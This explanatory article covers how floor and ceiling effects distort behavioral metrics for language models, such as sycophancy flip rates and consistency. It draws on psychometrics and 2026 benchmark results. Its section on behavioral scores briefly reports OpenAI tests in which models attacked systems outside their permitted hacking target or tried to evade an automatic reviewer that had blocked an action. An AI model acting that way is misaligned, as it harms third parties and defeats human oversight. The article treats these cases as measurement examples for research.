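# Floor and Ceiling Effects in Behavioral Metrics for Language Models

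## What are floor and ceiling effects, and how do they reach measures of model behavior?

A ceiling effect is the loss of information that occurs when a test is so easy that scores cluster at the highest possible value. A floor effect is the same loss when a test is so hard that scores cluster at the lowest possible value or at the level expected from guessing. Psychologists and education researchers have worked with both problems for decades, and they now matter for research on language models. Papers on AI safety often compare the behavior of small and large models, such as how easily a user can talk a model out of a correct answer. The scores in these papers have a minimum and a maximum, and most of them depend on how often the model is right in the first place.

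The Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test that doctors use to screen for dementia, has a maximum of 30 points, and many healthy young adults score at or near the top. Green, Shafto and colleagues (2015), in *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort*, examined the scores of 2,680 people aged 18 to over 88. Scores varied more in the older groups, which Green and colleagues traced to the young people's scores having almost no room to differ. Without that explanation, the pattern would seem to support a common belief among researchers on ageing that people become less alike as they grow old. On a test of retelling a story after a delay, they found no evidence that the spread changed with age. A ceiling can distort a comparison of small and large models in the same way.

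The 30-point scale cuts off differences in latent ability, the unbounded quantity that a bounded test score stands in for. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression with ceiling or floor*, write this relation as a rule. Let *a* be the lowest score on the scale, *b* the highest and *y\** the true score. The observed score equals *y\** when *y\** lies between *a* and *b*, *a* when *y\** is at or below *a*, and *b* when *y\** is at or above *b*. Two people who would earn 33 and 41 points on a longer test therefore both get 30. Averages come out too low at a ceiling and too high at a floor, and the spread comes out too small. With language models the limit is usually softer. The score is the share of correct answers, which gradually approaches 100% as ability grows, so equal gains in ability add fewer and fewer points. The logit scale, ln(p/(1−p)),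 where p is that share, stretches those differences out again.

Multiple-choice tests also have a floor above zero, called chance level, which is the score that guessing would earn. On four-option questions chance level is 25%, so a score of 27% may reflect almost no knowledge of the material. A model usually scores well below chance only when something, such as a misleading hint, steers it toward wrong answers. Researchers therefore also need the model's baseline accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly with no pressure, hint or other manipulation.

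### The four behavioral metrics

Consistency is the tendency to give the same answer to the same question. Researchers ask each question several times, often reworded or with the options in a new order, and calculate the share of answer pairs that agree. Sycophancy is the tendency to side with the user at the expense of the truth. Researchers usually measure it with the flip rate, which is the share of challenged answers that change after the user objects or states an opinion. Some papers count only changes from right to wrong, as a share of the answers that were right at the start.

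Faithfulness is the degree to which the reasoning a model writes before answering reflects what led to the answer. In one common test, researchers add a hint to the question, such as a remark that a professor favors option C. Among the questions where the hint changed the answer, the score is the share where the written reasoning mentions the hint. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its share of answers.

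Calibration is the only one of the four measures whose formula explicitly includes accuracy. Accuracy enters the other three less visibly, often through the choice of denominator.

### How accuracy gets into a behavioral score

Some scores are too close to a limit to move much. A model that is right 97% of the time can gain at most 3 points from any improvement, while a model at 60% can gain 40. Suppose a new prompt corrects a third of each model's mistakes. The strong model rises by 1 point and the weak one by about 13, so if a paper reports only points, the prompt will seem to help mainly weak models. Near the floor, a weak model can look robust because it has little accuracy to lose. A model at 30% on four-option questions is only 5 points above guessing, so a distraction that ruins a strong model's accuracy barely lowers the weak model's.

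A model can have high agreement without any knowledge. One that always answers "A" is perfectly consistent, and it scores 25% on accuracy if the correct options are evenly spread over the four letters. Accuracy alone also raises agreement, because a question has one right answer and several wrong ones. A model that is right 90% of the time, draws each answer afresh and spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options will match its own earlier answer on about 81% of questions. At 50% accuracy, the same model will match it on about 33%. Real models tend to repeat their mistakes, so actual figures are higher, but a gap of this kind between two models does not show that one is steadier.

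Accuracy also changes the outcome mix, the proportion of right to wrong answers over which a metric is averaged. Two models could respond to an objecting user in the same way, each giving up 10% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. If one has a baseline accuracy of 90% and the other 40%, the first has a flip rate of 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14%, while the second has a flip rate of 34%. The less accurate model therefore appears more than twice as sycophantic. Neither flip rate is close to 0 or 100%, so a check for scores crowded near those bounds would not detect the problem.

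The last difficulty is a shortage of informative items. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model with 97% accuracy makes 30 mistakes, so there are only 30 cases for measuring how often it corrects a mistake when challenged. If it corrects half of them, the usual 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. A model with 60% accuracy makes 400 mistakes, which reduces the margin to about 5 points at the same correction rate. A weak model gives few right answers, so there are few cases for measuring how it responds when a user challenges a right answer.

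The model that always answers "A" gets a better consistency score than it should, while the change in outcome mix makes a weak model look worse than it is. Because these distortions differ in direction, a reader cannot correct for them by lowering every large model's score a little.

### Artifacts and real effects of capability

Some links between accuracy and behavior are real. A strong model may resist pressure because it has learned the correct answer, which matters to the user arguing with it. A measurement artifact, by contrast, is a difference in scores between models that respond similarly in similar situations, as with the flip rates of 14% and 34% above. If the strong model abandoned 5% of its correct answers under pressure and the weak model abandoned 20%, the difference would remain even when comparing only initially correct answers.

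Even then, the difference is hard to explain. A model that knows 20% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses at the rest scores 40%, and half of its right answers are lucky. A model that knows 96% scores 97%, and only about one in a hundred of its right answers is lucky. Dropping a lucky guess when someone objects is reasonable, so the weaker model could give way more often just because it knows less, without any stronger tendency to please. The reason may not matter to a company choosing a model for its customers, since they end up with a wrong answer either way, but it matters to a researcher studying whether larger models have a stronger tendency to please, because the flip rate can't separate the two explanations.

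In psychology, Wang and Li similarly distinguish a ceiling effect from a performance asymptote, which is the highest level a learner can really reach. They also note that a zero in a survey of drinking can be a true zero. In those cases the identical scores are correct, and a statistical method that treats them as cut off at a limit would produce differences that do not exist. A flip rate of 0% is ambiguous in the same way. The model may never yield to pressure, or the pressure in the test may have been too weak to move any model of that strength.

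### How quickly benchmarks fill up

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare models. It is saturated when the best models score so close together near the top that chance could explain their order. Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied text benchmarks that major developers had used in their reports between January 2022 and November 2025. Their saturation index, as described in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), is exp(−R²), where R is a normalized measure of the spread among the top five scores. The index approaches 1 as the spread vanishes, and values of 0.7 and above count as high. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, reports that the study found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. The rate was only somewhat lower for newer benchmarks, at 42.9% for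 those less than two years old and 54.5% for those more than five years old.

Two cases from 2026 went faster than those figures would suggest. The first is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions, in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal. At the launch in March, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported that humans could solve every game, while four leading AI models scored between 0.10% and 0.50% (*ARC-AGI-3* (2026)). The scoring rule compares a model's number of moves with a human baseline and gives later levels more weight, so the opening level carries one fifteenth of a game's score. A model would earn about 0.50% by finishing the opening level at human speed in four of the 55 test games and nothing else, and 0.10% corresponds to fewer than one such level. The gap between the highest and lowest launch scores was therefore equivalent to about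 three opening levels, which the designers admit random play can sometimes solve. Soon afterwards, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, below the 0.50% of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, but a difference this small is not evidence of a decline in ability.

Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16% by July 24, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page, and OpenAI's GPT-6 scored 99.95% on September 2. Many smaller models stayed at the floor. The table gives scores for six models released in October and November 2026 on ARC-AGI-3 and the two older tests in the series.

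| Model (developer) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version (DeepSeek) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |
| Mercury 3 Preview (Inception) | 88.5% | 61.8% | 0.17% |

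GPT-6.2 and Inkling 2 Small differ by 2 points on ARC-AGI-1, 14 on ARC-AGI-2 and 97 on ARC-AGI-3. The tests differ in more than difficulty, so they don't all measure the same thing. Still, researchers who used only ARC-AGI-1 would conclude that the two models are nearly equal, and those who used only ARC-AGI-3 would struggle to rank the two lowest-scoring models.

Part of the gap may also come from the test setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for the flagship version of GPT-6 in two setups. In one, the model could carry forward only its own written notes. In the other, OpenAI's adapter preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize ran both setups at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% without the adapter and from 96.7% to 99.9% with it, so extra thinking seems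 to matter a great deal in the first setup and hardly at all in the second. The adapter may make long deliberation unnecessary, or it may make these games too easy for the benefit to show up in the scores. It is impossible to tell which from scores this close to 100%.

FrontierMath Tier 4, the second case, is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to henry's (2026) report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI had written that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13% (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% (Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the tier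 saturated in September 2026.

The earlier and later scores come from slightly different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Before that, a model with perfect mathematics could have lost points to faulty problems, so the true ceiling may have been well below 100%. Of the 43 remaining problems, 41 are private, and a score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers out of 41. That leaves only one mistake for a researcher studying how GPT-6 Astra handles its mistakes on these problems. At the launch, the shortage was of right answers, and a researcher studying how models defend them would have had two or three to work with.

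A harder test can produce a floor effect again. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved as of August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored 0%, so those four are tied however much they differ on other tests.

Scores for behavior have started to reach their limits too. OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible hacking task would attack something outside its permitted target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2% of the time without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0.0% of the time. That is a large change, but an even better-behaved successor could only tie GPT-6 Astra's score. Another OpenAI test measured how often a model tries to get around an automatic reviewer that has blocked its action. The rate fell from 0.29% to 0.00%, so the older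 model had left almost no room for improvement. A more capable model might also have less reason to break rules, because it can finish more tasks honestly. OpenAI's result is evidence against that explanation for the reviewer test, because GPT-6 Astra made no attempt even when the reviewer was easy to evade and the task was impossible by permitted means.

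## What can be concluded from scores close to zero or 100%?

Psychometrics, the study of how to measure psychological traits, has several methods for handling scores that cluster at the minimum or maximum. Researchers who study language models also need methods for small samples, because a score of exactly 0% or 100% may come from only a few dozen trials.

### The 15% rule

The best-known check for a ceiling effect is whether more than 15% of people get the best possible score. McHorney and Tarlov (1995), in *Individual-patient monitoring in clinical practice*, applied this limit to both the best and worst possible scores on five health questionnaires that doctors might use to follow individual patients. Four of the questionnaires had published figures, and each of those had at least one scale that exceeded the limit. On the disability scale of the Duke Health Profile, 72% of patients had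 the best possible score. *Quality criteria were proposed for measurement properties of health status questionnaires* (2007) later made the 15% limit a general standard, based on existing guidelines and its authors' consensus.

McHorney and Tarlov set this threshold by convention, without deriving it, and other researchers use different ones. *Assessment of the Psychometric Properties of the Tampa Scale of Kinesiophobia*, which concerns a questionnaire on fear of movement, uses 20%, and *Reliability and validity of the Arabic version of the Early Onset Scoliosis* accepts anything below 30%. In *Does Our Instrument Include the Right Response Options?*, Ayasse and Bocell (2025) simulated 500 people and looked for the point at which total scores were off by more than half a standard deviation. The share of people in the top category did not determine that point by itself, because it also depended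 on the number of response categories and the number of skewed items.

The rule suits people taking a test better than it suits models. A questionnaire gives hundreds of people one score each, so the share of them at the maximum is meaningful. A model comparison may involve five models and 1,000 questions. A model with 97% accuracy is not at the maximum, so it doesn't count toward a ceiling effect under the rule, even if it leaves few mistakes to study. If one of the five models reaches 100%, the share at the maximum jumps from 0 to 20%, which exceeds the rule's limit. Counting questions instead of models doesn't help, because a right-or-wrong question can only be scored at its minimum or maximum.

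Counting top answers can mislead even when the respondents are people. Virijai, Prima and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling Effects in Satisfaction-Based Survey Items*, analyzed the answers of 348 trainee science teachers in Indonesia on a four-point scale. About half chose the top answer on the 22 items about satisfaction with teaching, so all 22 failed the 15% rule by a wide margin. But on the items about lectures, the mean was 3.503 and 50.3% chose 4, so practically everyone else must have chosen 3. These items worked as two-option questions with an even split, which is the split that separates people best. The data may still miss differences among those who chose 4, but the 15% rule does not measure those differences.

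### How ordinary statistics behave near a limit

Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods*, define a ceiling effect as a pattern in which equal gains in the underlying trait add less and less to the score, as already seen with accuracy. For example, one extra unit on the logit scale raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 97% only to 98.9%. They take the idea from measurement theory, where the standard example is the speed of light, since adding speed to something already moving at that speed changes nothing.

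To see how this affects common tests, they simulated two groups of 50 scores with a fixed difference in the underlying trait, then moved both groups toward the floor. They used six kinds of distribution, ran each setting 10,000 times, and counted how often each test detected the difference. The tests included Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming equal spread, F-tests for designs with more groups, tests based on ranks, and a t-test that discards the most extreme scores. They also tracked confidence intervals and Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the typical spread.

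In most settings, the difference between the two groups was detected in nearly every run when the floor effect was small and in hardly any when it was large. Cohen's d shrank toward zero throughout, although the underlying difference stayed the same. Because the two groups always differed, the two-group simulations measured how often real effects were missed but not how often false ones were found. In designs with two factors, the F-test on raw scores sometimes found an interaction that did not exist, and nearly all methods had trouble finding a real one when it did not change the order of the groups. For language models, the factors might be model size and pressure from a user, and an interaction would mean that pressure affects large and small models differently.

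Misleading confidence intervals are more worrying than missed effects. With raw scores from a gamma distribution, which is skewed and has a floor at zero, the estimated difference shrank toward zero and its confidence interval narrowed as the data got worse, so a researcher would have grown more confident in a wrong answer. After a log transform, the estimate stayed near the true value and the interval widened, as it should when the scores contain less information. The logit transform did the same for continuous scores between 0 and 1, and a t-test on the transformed scores found the difference up to 19.1 percentage points more often than a rank-based test.

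Transforms did not correct for floor and ceiling effects when scores were counts of successes, the case closest to a model's accuracy. With a maximum of seven successes per score, the estimated difference still shrank after a logit transform, and the rank-based test outperformed the transformed t-test by up to 25.3 points. The logit of exactly 0 or 100% is also infinite, so researchers have to move those scores inward by an arbitrary amount. For discrete data, Šimkovic and Träuble recommend models that include the limits. For right and wrong answers, the usual choice is logistic regression, which uses the individual answers and models the probability of a correct one on the logit scale.

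The same study also suggests that a ceiling can be blamed too readily for a missing effect. In 2008, the psychologist Simone Schnall reported that people judged moral transgressions less harshly after reading words related to cleanliness. A replication found no such effect, and Schnall attributed the failure to a ceiling because many participants had given the maximum rating. Šimkovic and Träuble simulated ratings with the original effect and increasingly strong ceilings, and found that the effect would very probably have remained visible at the ceiling levels in the replication. Only one of the six dilemmas had ratings close enough to the ceiling to hide the effect, and only under one of the two models they fitted.

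### Tobit models

A Tobit model tries to recover the averages that a test would have produced without its limits. The version by Wang and Li starts from the assumption that true scores follow a normal curve with an unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ. For any candidate values of μ and σ, each observed score contributes a term:

- A score between the limits contributes the height of the normal curve at that score.
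- A score at the ceiling *b* contributes 1 − Φ((*b* − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the probability that the true score lies at *b* or above.
- A score at the floor *a* contributes Φ((*a* − μ)/σ), the probability that the true score lies at *a* or below.

Software multiplies the terms and searches for the μ and σ that make the product largest. When the same people take a test twice, Wang and Li add a shared factor so that each person's two scores can be correlated.

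In one set of their simulations, the true mean was the same on both occasions, but the later scores were spread 1.5 times as widely. A ceiling cuts more from the wider distribution, so the later mean appears to fall. With 30% of the earlier scores at the ceiling, a paired t-test on 100 people gave a false positive in 46.0% of runs, compared with an intended rate of 5%. With 500 people, the rate rose to 99.2% because the bias stayed the same while the margin of error shrank. The Tobit models kept false positives close to 5%.

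Estimates of interactions were even less accurate. When 10% of the scores on one predictor were at the ceiling and the outcome had the same cutoff, ordinary regression underestimated a real interaction by more than 90% in the simulations where the predictors were correlated. A researcher studying whether pressure affects strong models more than weak ones is looking for an interaction.

Wang and Li also reanalyzed a memory test in which 96 young adults heard 12 words and recalled as many as they could. A third of them had a perfect score on one occasion and 41.7% on the next. An ordinary t-test gave an improvement of 0.18 words (p = 0.094), while the Tobit model gave 0.38 words (p = 0.045). The estimates differ because the Tobit model assumes a shape for the curve above 12 words, where there are no data. Wang and Li say the model assumes a normal distribution and leave open how well it works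 when that assumption doesn't hold.

Tobit models assume that scores come from a normally distributed variable cut off at a limit. This assumption fits most model evaluations poorly, because each answer is either right or wrong and an accuracy of 97% is an average of such answers. Tobit models make more sense for graded scores with a cap, such as a rating from 0 to 100 of how flattering a reply is, provided that many replies rated 100 would have scored higher on a longer scale.

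### Where a test stops telling models apart

Item response theory, the standard framework behind many large educational tests, works with individual questions instead of total scores. It assigns each model an ability θ and describes each question with a few parameters. In the version with a guessing parameter, the probability of a correct answer is

P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how steeply the chance of success rises with ability around that difficulty. The guessing parameter *c* is the success rate of a model with no relevant ability, about 0.25 with four options. In that case, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5% chance of success, halfway between guessing and certainty.

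The formula also gives the amount of information that a question provides about a model's ability:

I(θ) = a² × (1 − P)/P × ((P − c)/(1 − c))²

Information falls toward zero at the top because 1 − P approaches zero, and at the bottom because P approaches *c*. The test information curve is the sum of the information from all questions at each level of ability, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the curve's height. The table shows the results for a test of 100 four-option questions, all with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The last column is the smallest gap between the estimates of two similar models that would be statistically significant at the 5% level.

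| Ability θ | Expected accuracy | Test information | Standard error | Significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 26.3% | 0.09 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| −2 | 33.9% | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| 0 | 62.5% | 15.0 | 0.26 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 91.1% | 7.6 | 0.36 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 98.7% | 1.3 | 0.87 | 2.4 |

A one-unit gap in ability is clear between models in the middle of the range but can't be distinguished from noise between models scoring near 99% or near 34%. Without guessing, the test's information would be about 1.8 at abilities of both −4 and +4. Guessing removes 95% of the information at the lower end but only a quarter at the upper end, so weak models are especially hard to rank on multiple-choice tests. Information peaks at an accuracy of 68%, slightly above the point where ability equals difficulty.

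Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, which makes the curve lower and wider. Adding questions of the same difficulty raises the curve without shifting it, so researchers look for harder ones once models score close to 100%.

Psychologists typically estimate the parameters of each question from hundreds or thousands of people, while a study of language models may have only a few dozen models. Many of these models share training data and therefore make some of the same mistakes, but the standard theory treats errors as independent once ability is known. The guessing parameter *c* also describes some weak models badly. A model that always answers "A" is right every time on questions where "A" is correct and wrong every time on the rest, and no single value of *c* can express this.

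### Intervals when there are few events or none

Even a perfectly designed test leaves uncertainty because it has a limited number of trials. The usual 95% interval for a rate p over n trials is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations are approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the formula fails at scores of 0% and 100%. If a model gets every question right or every question wrong, p(1 − p) is zero, so the interval has zero width and implies complete certainty, even after only three questions.

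Near 0% or 100%, the interval can also include impossible values. For GPT-6 Astra's 40 correct answers out of 41 on FrontierMath Tier 4, the formula gives a range from 92.8% to 102.3%.

Two older methods avoid both problems. The Wilson interval contains every rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from that rate instead of the observed one. For 40 out of 41, it runs from 87.4% to 99.6%. The exact interval, also known as Clopper-Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly. It excludes any rate at which the probability of a result at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would be below 2.5%. For the same result, it runs from 87.1% to 99.9%.

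Bowyer and colleagues compared these methods on 80,000 simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions each. The usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed answers, also contained it too rarely. After a perfect score, a bootstrap interval has zero width, because every resample contains only correct answers. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and consider the exact interval wider than necessary.

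If an event does not occur in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. An event with rate p has probability (1 − p)^n of not occurring in n trials. Setting this probability to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n. The table compares the upper limits after zero events.

| Trials without an event | Usual interval | Wilson | Exact | Rule of three |
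|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 16.1% | 16.8% | 15.0% |
| 100 | 0% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.38% | 0.37% | 0.30% |

The rule of three gives slightly lower limits because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, while the intervals split it between both sides.

A reported rate of "0.00%" means little without the number of trials. In OpenAI's test with an automatic reviewer, the rate fell from 0.29% to 0.00%. Ruling out, at the 95% level, that the newer model's rate is still 0.29% takes about 1,030 trials without a single attempt.

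The trials must also be independent. If 300 runs consist of 30 scenarios replayed ten times each, they may contain little more information than 30 runs, for which the limit is 10% instead of 1%. Researchers often widen their intervals to account for such clusters, but the usual correction is calculated from how far each result is from the average. When every result is zero, those distances are also zero, so the corrected interval still has no width.

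The same arithmetic applies to a single question asked many times. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked models for 21 separate verdicts on each of 240 short moral stories to find where a model was undecided before any user objected. On many stories, all 21 verdicts agreed. As Huang and Zhang note, this is compatible with a probability of up to 13% for the other verdict, since 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133. A model that gives the other verdict 5% of the time will produce 21 matching answers about one time in three. Some of the stories on which a model seems certain will therefore get a different verdict on the next attempt without any pressure, and a researcher who ignores this will count the change as giving in to the user.

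### One greedy answer or many samples

Many evaluations collect only one answer per question and use greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next piece of text. This makes results easy to reproduce, but it can turn a moderate rate into zero. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that abandons its answer under pressure in 20% of random draws. The measured rate under greedy decoding is 0%, because the model's most likely response is still to keep its answer.

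Greedy decoding can also inflate a score. If the model gave in on 60% of draws for every question, the greedy score would be 100%. When the model's reply is a single letter, the greedy score is the share of questions on which the model gives in more than half the time. Greedy decoding can thus create a floor or ceiling effect even when the behavior's actual rate is far from 0% or 100%. The greedy score is accurate for a product that uses greedy decoding, but not for one that samples its answers.

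One random draw per question is enough to get the average right. Over 100 questions, the model in the example would give in about 20 times. But a single draw per question can't show whether the model gives in occasionally on every question or always on a fifth of them, so Gupta and colleagues took 20 draws per question. If the model gives in 20% of the time on a question, the chance that all 20 draws miss the behavior is about 1.2%.

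### Supporting a claim of no effect

A small sample or a compressed score can produce a nonsignificant result even when a real difference exists, yet researchers often conclude from such a result that two models behave alike or that an intervention has no effect. An equivalence test requires positive evidence of similarity. Before looking at the data, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The common procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), then checks whether the data rule out differences above the upper margin and below the lower margin. In practice, the 90% confidence interval for the difference has to fit entirely between the two.

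Suppose two models have flip rates of 10% and 11%, and the equivalence margin is 5 percentage points. With 500 challenged answers per model, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −2.2 to +4.2 points, so the researcher can call the models equivalent. With 100 answers per model, it runs from −6.1 to +8.1 points, so the comparison is inconclusive. An ordinary significance test finds no significant difference in either case. Similarly, when an interval includes zero, Huang and Zhang call the result unresolved rather than treating it as evidence of no effect.

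However, an equivalence test does not correct for compressed scores. In Šimkovic and Träuble's simulations, as the floor effect grew, the test more often classified two different groups as equivalent for three of the six kinds of data. A Bayesian t-test, which compares the hypotheses of equal and different means, eventually favored equal means for all six, even where the confidence interval was wide.

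The Indonesian survey shows how this can happen. Virijai and colleagues tested whether satisfaction with teaching was related to motivation. The average correlation across 132 pairs of items was −0.004, and an equivalence test placed it within a margin of ±0.10, which they took as formal evidence of a negligible relationship. But the items within each topic were barely related to each other. The average correlation between an item and the rest of its group was between 0.12 and 0.17 for satisfaction and 0.04 for motivation. By a rough calculation, even if satisfaction and motivation were perfectly related, these items would correlate across the two topics at only about 0.03 to 0.04, so the test would still have found equivalence.

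An equivalence margin is only useful if the score could have moved by more than the margin. Gupta and colleagues faced this problem when they studied how a formatting instruction affects the rate at which a model gives in to a user's objection. On multiple-choice questions, the small model Qwen3-4B gave in only 4.7% of the time without the instruction. Adding it could lower the rate by at most 4.7 points, so no reduction could have reached the 5-point margin for a meaningful change. When the model answered in its own words, the rate without the instruction was 35.6%, so it could have moved by more than 5 points in either direction. In that format, moving the instruction from the user's objection to the original question changed the rate by 0.7 points, and an equivalence test supported the conclusion that the instruction's position made no meaningful difference for this model.

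## Can the choice of scale create or remove a difference between two models?

An equivalence margin of 5 percentage points treats a point lost at 50% accuracy as equal to a point lost at 99%. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, use a driving example to show why the choice of scale matters. Over 100 km, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The increases are equal in speed but not in time saved, and neither unit is wrong. Similarly, whether two models change equally under pressure can depend on whether the change is measured in percentage points or logits.

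### The same pressure at different levels of accuracy

Suppose a user's objection lowers every model's accuracy by 1 on the logit scale, which divides the odds of a correct answer by e, or about 2.72. A model with 90% accuracy has odds of 9 to 1. The objection reduces them to 3.31 to 1, or 76.8% accuracy. It also takes a model from 50% to 26.9% and another from 99% to 97.3%. The losses are 13.2, 23.1 and 1.7 percentage points, although all three models are equally susceptible by assumption.

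Equal losses in points give the opposite impression. A drop of 5 points is 0.20 logits for a model that starts at 50% and 1.84 logits for one that starts at 99%, so the stronger model seems about nine times as susceptible on the logit scale.

Guessing changes these figures. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest, so its accuracy is 0.25 + 0.75*k*. Suppose also that pressure lowers the logit of *k* by 1. A model with 50% accuracy knows a third of the answers, so its odds of knowing an answer are 1 to 2. Pressure reduces these odds to 1 to 5.44, so the model then knows 15.5% of the answers and scores 36.7%.

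| Accuracy before pressure | After 1 logit, no guessing | After 1 logit, 25% guessing | Loss of 5 points in logits, no guessing | Loss of 5 points in logits, 25% guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13.6% | 26.9% | 0.25 | infinite |
| 50% | 26.9% | 36.7% | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 76.8% | 77.9% | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 99% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 1.84 | 1.86 |

Without guessing, the 50% model loses 10 points more than the 90% model. With guessing, they lose 13.3 and 12.1 points respectively, so they would look about equally susceptible in a paper that reports only points. The 30% model loses just 3.1 points and looks robust, but a loss of 5 points would mean it had no knowledge left, which no finite amount of pressure can cause in this calculation. For the 99% model, guessing makes almost no difference.

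The columns with guessing apply only if a model picks at random once it abandons the right answer. That isn't the case when a user insists on one particular wrong option, so researchers can't choose the correction from the question format alone.

### Removable interactions

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, used an imaginary memory experiment to illustrate the general problem. People study material under one of two conditions and take a test after 5 or 20 seconds. The share of correct answers falls more in one condition, so a researcher might conclude that people forget faster in that condition. Loftus drew four rising curves that could link the quality of stored information to the chance of a correct answer. The conclusion holds under two of the curves. Under the third, people forget equally fast in both conditions, and under the fourth, they forget more slowly in the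 condition where the score fell more.

An interaction is removable if a monotone transformation can make it vanish. Such a transformation stretches or squeezes the scale but keeps the scores in order. Suppose pressure takes a strong model from 90% to 82% and a weak one from 60% to 45%. Which model appears more susceptible depends on the scale. In percentage points, the weak model loses more, 15 against 8. On the logit scale, the strong model loses slightly more, 0.68 against 0.61. On the probit scale, which converts each percentage into a position on the normal curve, the losses are nearly equal, 0.37 for the strong model and 0.38 for the weak one.

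Some interactions remain under every order-preserving change of scale. If pressure lowers the strong model's accuracy from 90% to 50% and the weak model's from 60% to 55%, their lines cross on a graph. The strong model's drop includes the whole range from 60% to 55%, so it is the larger drop on any scale that preserves order. The interaction also remains if pressure lowers one model's accuracy and raises the other's, because no order-preserving change of scale turns a rise into a fall.

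Loftus also counted a third pattern as safe, in which one group changes and the other does not change at all. Wagenmakers and colleagues call this pattern borderline because an exact zero is very hard to establish, especially when scores are at chance level or at the ceiling. An example is a small language model that scores 26% on four-option questions both with and without pressure.

Crossing interactions are rare in practice. Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and classified only 4 as impossible to remove by changing the scale. They also showed 100 people, mostly psychology students and professors, invented results that included a removable interaction, and asked whether a conclusion about an underlying mental process followed from them. Four of the 100 explained that the removable interaction depended on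 the scale.

A researcher who knows something about the shape of the curve can conclude more. If models can't gain points by guessing, the logistic curve flattens as ability rises above the 50% mark, so each point lost near the top stands for a larger change in ability. Suppose a strong model falls from 95% to 80% and a weak one from 70% to 62%. The strong model has lost more points, and each of them stands for a larger loss of ability. By Loftus's analysis, it has then lost more on every latent scale with a curve that flattens in this way. When the weak model loses more points, which is the pattern a ceiling tends to produce, it remains unclear which model lost more ability.

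Adding more conditions can also help, because with three models and three levels of pressure, researchers can check whether any scale would make the lines parallel. The following table applies one of Loftus's numerical examples to language models.

| Model | Strong pressure | Mild pressure | No pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Medium | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Small | 10% | 35% | 55% |

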